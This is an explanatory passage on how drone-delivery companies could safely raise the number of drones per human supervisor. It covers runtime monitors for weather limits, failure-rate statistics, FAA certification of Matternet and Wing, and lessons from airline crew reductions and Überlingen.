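Weather is a good worked example because operators leave much of its handling to supervisors, and in the simulation by Adams and colleagues, several Wing pilots missed a report of strong wind. Handling weather involves four decisions: noticing that conditions have reached a limit, stopping departures, dealing with the drones already in the air, and resuming flights.

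The hazards are a gust that the motors can't correct and a headwind that drains the battery. The company should turn these into a claim that evidence could prove wrong. For example, it might claim that no drone takes off when the wind anywhere on its route is above 20 knots or is forecast to rise above 25 knots before landing. This assumes that the drone's tested limit is 25 knots, and the five-knot gap allows for wind that rises during the trip.

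The replacement could use a wind sensor at each launch site, wind estimates from the drift of airborne drones, and a forecast. Software would block departures if any source exceeded its limit or if a reading was more than two minutes old. The age check matters because a sensor frozen at eight knots looks like a calm day.

Software could compare the battery charge of each drone already flying with the wind and send the drone home or to a prepared site. A person could still decide when to restart flights. If they restart too late, the company would lose some deliveries but nobody would be endangered, so there is little safety reason to hurry or automate that decision.

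### A simple monitor over complicated software

The departure block is a small example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides complex software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains a common version called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks for an imminent breach of a safety limit. If it detects one, a switch transfers control to a verified backup.

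If a simple monitor enforces the safety limits, engineers don't have to verify the more complicated software completely. A company might use machine learning to schedule thousands of deliveries, and nobody could check every decision the scheduler might make, but engineers can check a rule that compares a few wind readings with a limit. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) applies this idea to drones, with monitors that enforce limits on height, speed and location and can start contingency procedures.

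However, a monitor can miss a fault if its inputs are wrong. Amazon's drones at Pendleton switched off their motors because of false height readings, and a monitor using the same readings would not have detected the problem.

The monitor can also become too complicated to trust. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that engineers must assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to a higher standard than the software they protect against. A monitor that has to make decisions under uncertainty may need complex software of its own and be at least as hard to assure as the original. For example, a monitor can easily compare the wind with a limit, but it would have to make a much harder judgment to predict whether a thunderstorm 15 miles away will reach a particular suburb in six minutes. A company would do better to stop flights whenever a storm is within 15 miles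 and accept the lost deliveries.

A monitor on one drone doesn't protect the others. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) points out that the industry standard for runtime assurance covers a single drone and has no way to pass the cause of a switch to the rest of the group. In the Tolleson crane accident, the drone that most needed protecting was still on the ground. Holding departures after a drone disappears therefore requires a second monitor that covers the whole fleet.

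Finally, the backup has to be safe. A drone that hasn't taken off can safely stay on the ground, but one that lands at once during a flight may come down somewhere dangerous, as a Wing drone did when it landed on a power line in Australia.

### Testing the replacement

**Simulation** is the cheapest test. The company could replay ten years of recorded weather at each launch site and count the departures that the software would have wrongly allowed. This would cover storms that are too rare to wait for. But weather stations may miss gusts between tall buildings, and a simulated drone behaves only as its designers expect. A plausible model can be badly wrong, as was the workload model that predicted overload for Wing's pilots.

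**Fault injection** means causing faults on purpose to test whether the protection still works when its own parts fail. Engineers could freeze a wind reading, cut off the forecast, make two sensors disagree or delay the order to stop. The tests cover only the faults that engineers think of.

**A shadow trial** tests the software in real service without relying on it. Supervisors carry on as before while the software records when it would have stopped flights. The most useful cases are those where a supervisor stopped flights and the software would not have. Either the software missed something or the supervisor was too cautious, and someone independent of the company should judge which. The trial also measures how often supervisors miss bad weather. Without that figure, a regulator might hold the software to a standard that human supervisors don't meet.

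For a task like this, the number of times the software faced bad weather matters more than the number of hours it ran. If the software handles 300 separate episodes without a miss, the company can be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than about one in 100. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes, again without a miss. Collecting that many from real weather will be slow, because one storm that crosses 20 launch sites in an afternoon is closer to one episode than to 20.

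### Raising the ratio in stages

The FAA describes its past approach to drones as "crawl-walk-run", starting with small operations that produce data before allowing larger ones. The same approach would suit the supervision ratio. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Drones per supervisor | Who stops flights for weather | Move on after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The supervisor, while software only records | 300 episodes with no dangerous miss | The software misses one |
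| 20 | The supervisor or the software | A full storm season | A drone takes off outside the limits |
| 30 | The software, though the supervisor can also stop flights | Six months, including drills in which many drones fail at once | The same happens, or alerts wait longer than in the tests |
| 40 | As at 30 | No further increase without a new application | As at 30, or an untested change to the software |

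The conditions for restoring the earlier number of supervisors should be events that happen well before anyone gets hurt. A take-off in excessive wind is a good condition because it shows that the protection failed, even if the drone delivers its parcel and returns.

It must also be practical to reverse the change. A company that has halved its staff can't double it overnight, but it can halve the number of drones in the air. With six-minute trips, it could get from 1:40 back to 1:20 in a few minutes by slowing departures. The regulator should make this reduction in flights a condition of the approval, because flying fewer drones costs money and the company will be tempted to argue that the warning was a fluke.

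The safety case remains open to revision after the last stage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from service can strengthen, challenge or invalidate earlier claims. For example, a new tower block that funnels wind across a route could invalidate the choice of sensor sites before any drone has had trouble there.

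### What Matternet had to show

The FAA already certifies some drones largely through durability and reliability testing, in which the manufacturer flies them extensively and deliberately makes them fail. Matternet (2022) announced that its M2 had become the first non-military drone to receive a type certificate in the United States, after a four-year evaluation.

In a 2020 Federal Register notice, the FAA proposed testing Matternet's M2 drone mainly as a whole system, whereas engineers verify a conventional aircraft's design component by component. Matternet would have to fly the drone in all the conditions for which it wanted approval, with no failure that led to a loss of control, a flight outside the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the recovery zone. The pilot would need only average skill and alertness, so that exceptional piloting couldn't make up for a weak design. Matternet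 would then cause likely failures and show that the drone stayed under control.

*Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), from the industry standards body ASTM, describes the FAA's method at that time. Manufacturers had to shut down a motor, cut the command link during take-off and landing, disable satellite navigation, and switch off the entire control station in mid-flight. The last test is the closest to flying with no supervisor, because the drone must start its contingency procedure when nobody can send it commands.

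The tests of supervision were much less extensive. The M2's application allowed for up to 20 drones per pilot. For a ratio of 1:20, the ASTM document sets a minimum of two test operations. In one, a single pilot oversees 20 complete flights at once. In the other, at least three of the 20 drones fail together and at least one needs the pilot to act. A single success proves very little, because a pilot who would fail such a test 19 times in 20 still has a one in 20 chance of passing it on a single attempt. The FAA may have required more of Matternet, but it did not publish the detailed method. *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), by a team from ASSURE, recommended that the FAA publish it.

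When the FAA set criteria for Wing's Hummingbird drone, the Air Line Pilots Association wanted research into whether one pilot could handle several drones before the FAA wrote criteria for 20. The FAA replied in the Federal Register in 2024 that Wing would have to demonstrate both reliability and the response to failures at the highest ratio of drones to pilots. This is a fair answer about the aircraft but a weaker one about the pilot, because a pilot in a failure test expects a failure, while a supervisor at work may have gone 50 hours without one.

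The union also asked about drones that fly into bad weather by accident. The FAA's criteria require a way to detect rain, snow or ice that the drone isn't approved to fly in, and to make accidental flights into it less likely. But the agency considered tests in that weather unnecessary for these aircraft. The certificate is therefore some evidence that a drone can avoid bad weather, but little evidence of what happens if it flies into it.

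This route also can't currently lead to unattended flight. The FAA reserves it for "low-risk" drones, and the conditions ASSURE lists include a maximum of 20 aircraft per pilot and a command link that lets the pilot step in. A company that wanted 40 drones per supervisor, or no supervisor, would have to agree on different conditions with the FAA.

The process has also been slow. Early estimates put it at 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the main flight tests. The FAA also changed its method along the way. It first based the required flight hours on the population density below the drone, and later on a "reliability category". According to the Federal Register, the final criteria for another delivery drone, the Wingcopter 198, made the same kind of change, tying the tests to the limits on where and how the drone would fly. Some manufacturers gave up.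 Matternet's certificate didn't settle how many drones a pilot could supervise, since the FAA's 2023 exemption started its customer, UPS, at one drone per pilot.

### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Hogan Lovells writes in *How Matternet's drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification* that the M2 made "thousands of flights" in testing. The law firm advised Matternet, so it has an interest in making the tests sound thorough. Thousands of flights is a substantial test programme, but far too few to show that deaths are as rare as regulators want.

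The formula used earlier for European test hours gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* flight hours without a failure. Suppose Matternet flew 5,000 flights of 15 minutes each, or 1,250 hours, without a failure. The upper bound would be 3 ÷ 1,250, or one failure in about 417 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but there are too few flights to show that on their own.

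To show a rate below one per million hours, a company needs

*n* = 3 ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 3,000,000 failure-free hours.

A fleet that kept 20 drones in the air day and night would take 17 years to fly three million hours. Zipline's first 2.5 million deliveries, at six minutes each, total only 250,000 hours, so even a perfect record would give an upper bound of 12 events per million hours. At the planned million deliveries a day, three million hours would take a month, but if the service was unsafe, the regulator might not find out until it had grown to that size.

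The target can still be met after one failure, but the requirement rises from three million hours to about 4.7 million. For some of Wing's systems, the pilots' union suggested a stricter limit of one failure per billion flight hours. At a million deliveries a day, it would take 82 years to show that by flying. Airliner manufacturers support figures like this by analysing how independent parts could fail together, instead of waiting to accumulate the flight hours.

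Drone companies can also estimate the crash rate separately from the chance that a crash kills someone. If one crash in 100 kills someone, a rate of one death per million hours corresponds to one crash per 10,000 hours, which a company can show with only 30,000 crash-free hours. But the company then needs good evidence for the one-in-100 figure, which will be too low over crowded places such as street markets.

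None of these totals measures the supervisors' contribution separately. Suppose a company flies three million hours with one supervisor for every 20 drones and has no deaths, but its logs show 30 interventions that each prevented a fatal crash. Without the supervisors, there would have been ten fatal crashes per million hours. The regulator therefore needs the intervention records, and an independent assessment of what would have happened without the interventions, as much as it needs the flight hours.

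### New software and new cities

The calculation assumes that future flights will resemble past ones. A software update breaks that assumption because the hours before it were flown with different software. Amazon's update at Pendleton switched off the motors, and it could have done so even after a million safe hours.

A software update can also give every drone the same fault on the same day. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering in safety-critical industries, reports that when operators of digital controls in nuclear plants consider simultaneous failure, they worry most about software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs. A drone company could give the safety monitor different sensors and code from the software it monitors. It could also test a new version on a few drones while most of the fleet stays on the old one.

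Resetting the count to zero after every update would be too strict, since companies might then put off repairs. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, made a similar objection to the FAA's rules for reliability tests, arguing that a failure should not restart the count if the manufacturer has found the cause and fixed it. The FAA kept the discretion to require no more hours, some more hours or a complete restart, depending on how much redesign the failure requires. This is a sensible model for updates too. A new colour on the map needs no extra flights, but after a change to the way the drone judges its height, most of the earlier flights should no longer count.

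A fleet's average failure rate in one city may understate the risk in a new city, where conditions that were rare in the first may be common. Suppose a fleet has flown three million hours without a failure, but only 1% of them in fog. The company then has 30,000 hours in fog, which gives an upper bound of one failure per 10,000 hours in fog. If half the flights in a new coastal city will be in fog, the company can't rule out about 50 failures per million hours there, fifty times the upper bound for the old city. Machine-learning software's reported confidence can also be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which *GURU* gives as a reason for an independent check.

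A regulator could respond by allowing fewer drones per supervisor at first in each new city and after a major update. That would cost a large company little, since a new service usually starts with few flights.

### What airlines learned from changing the crew

Aviation has moved to smaller crews before. Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, engines and electrical systems. Manufacturers gradually automated much of this work and simplified the rest. In the 1960s the FAA dropped a rule that had tied the third crew member to the aircraft's weight, and began to judge the minimum crew by workload. The factors it considers include navigation, communication, handling emergencies and the possibility that a pilot falls ill. Unions continued to object, and in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners.

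The task force could draw on workload studies and on years of service by smaller jets, such as the DC-9, that already flew with two pilots. Drone regulators have no comparable public record of large services operating at different ratios of drones to supervisors. A more basic flaw in the analogy is that two trained people remained in the cockpit after the flight engineer left, with the same instruments, and could pick up any work the designers had overlooked. A drone company that removes its last supervisor has nobody left to do that.

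The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany led to a change in whose instructions pilots must follow, but not to smaller crews. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height. A controller in Zurich told the passenger crew to descend. The collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft then told that crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the computer, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The following year, ICAO made clear that pilots must follow the computer's command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

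This rested on the accident, a similar near-collision over Japan in 2001, and a sound technical argument. The two aircraft's computers coordinate their commands within seconds, while a controller sees older positions and may not know what the computers have ordered. A drone supervisor has much the same limitations, which is a good case for letting on-board avoidance overrule a supervisor's order in the last few seconds before a collision. But the airliners' computers could coordinate only because both aircraft carried them, and a drone can't coordinate with a helicopter that has no transmitter.

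The Überlingen collision does not support employing fewer people, either. The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, some of his equipment was out of service for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. The lessons of the accident included trusting the computer in an emergency and not leaving one person with too much to watch.

The most recent precedent is also the closest to a safety case. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one airline pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flew alone. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for EASA in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They divided a flight into scenarios, such as an engine failure or bad weather, and asked what the second pilot contributed in each and what could replace that contribution. Their evidence came from earlier research, interviews, a large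 survey and two sets of experiments in airliner simulators.

They found that several of the second pilot's jobs had no good enough replacement. A second pilot notices when a colleague has become incapacitated, after 90 seconds on average in one simulation, and can pick up subtle signs that sensors miss. The second pilot also checks decisions. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned. A pilot who has just woken may also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.

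The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to help, so the researchers did not count any benefit from them. They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots awake. AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA then decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. FLYING's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* reports that progress now depends on "smart cockpits" that automate more functions and monitor the crew.

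Drone regulators could copy the method and the burden of proof, but they couldn't apply the result to drones. An airliner over an ocean carries hundreds of people and may be hours from a runway, while a delivery drone carries a parcel and can often land within a minute. Some differences make drones the riskier case. For example, a supervisor who falls ill leaves 20 aircraft unattended. "As safe as before" is also a weaker standard for drones, because few outsiders know how safe one supervisor for 20 drones is, whereas two-pilot airliners have decades of excellent results.

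### The case for fewer supervisors

The best argument for reducing supervision is that people add errors as well as catching them. Suppose that over a million trips, supervisors prevent five crashes but also order 100 unnecessary landings. If one in ten of those landings damages something or hurts someone, the supervisors have caused ten accidents while preventing five. The real numbers could be much better or much worse, and a regulator should be able to find them in a company's logs. The worst example of human error is Überlingen, where a crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the correct one from the plane's computer. The Orlando light show also went wrong partly because nobody had sent the drones the correct file.

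Supervisors are also slow and inconsistent at some of the tasks on the list. Software applies a wind limit as reliably at the end of a 14-hour day as at the beginning. If software does a task better than a person in a fair test, keeping a person in charge of that task makes the service less safe, even though it may reassure people.

The money spent on supervisors could also do more good elsewhere. In the earlier example of a million deliveries a day, moving from 1:20 to 1:40 saved $36.5 million a year, which would pay for many wind sensors and rooftop scans for cranes. This argument holds only if the company spends the saving on safety, so a regulator could make that spending a condition of the higher ratio.

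Checking the supervisor's orders could prevent some human errors while keeping the benefit of the supervisor's judgement. In a Simplex system, the controller that the monitor overrides can be a human pilot. A monitor could refuse an order to land on a motorway and send the drone to the nearest prepared site.

### The case against

A safety case can justify replacing supervisors only in the tasks that someone has listed. Supervisors may matter most in situations no one has thought of, which a company can't test its software against. A coding error could also affect 40 drones at once, and a person is unlikely to make the same mistake. This is the strongest reason to keep someone who can stop the whole fleet, although it doesn't show that one person per 20 drones is the right number.

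Doubling the number of drones per supervisor from 20 to 40 saves only ten cents per parcel. The company and its customers share that saving, while the risk falls on people under the route, many of whom ordered nothing. They are entitled to ask for strong evidence, but much of it is confidential. Even the description of Wing's planned operations that the FAA used to set its tests is proprietary.

A trial could settle part of the disagreement. A company could randomly assign shifts to have 20 or 40 drones per supervisor, insert simulated faults without warning, and compare how many the supervisors notice and how quickly they respond. If supervisors notice 90% of the faults with 20 drones, the company would need about 200 faults at each ratio to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 80% with 40. At one fault per shift, 20 supervisors could finish the trial in 20 shifts each. The simulated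 faults would not put any parcels at risk, and the regulator could publish the results without revealing how the drones work.
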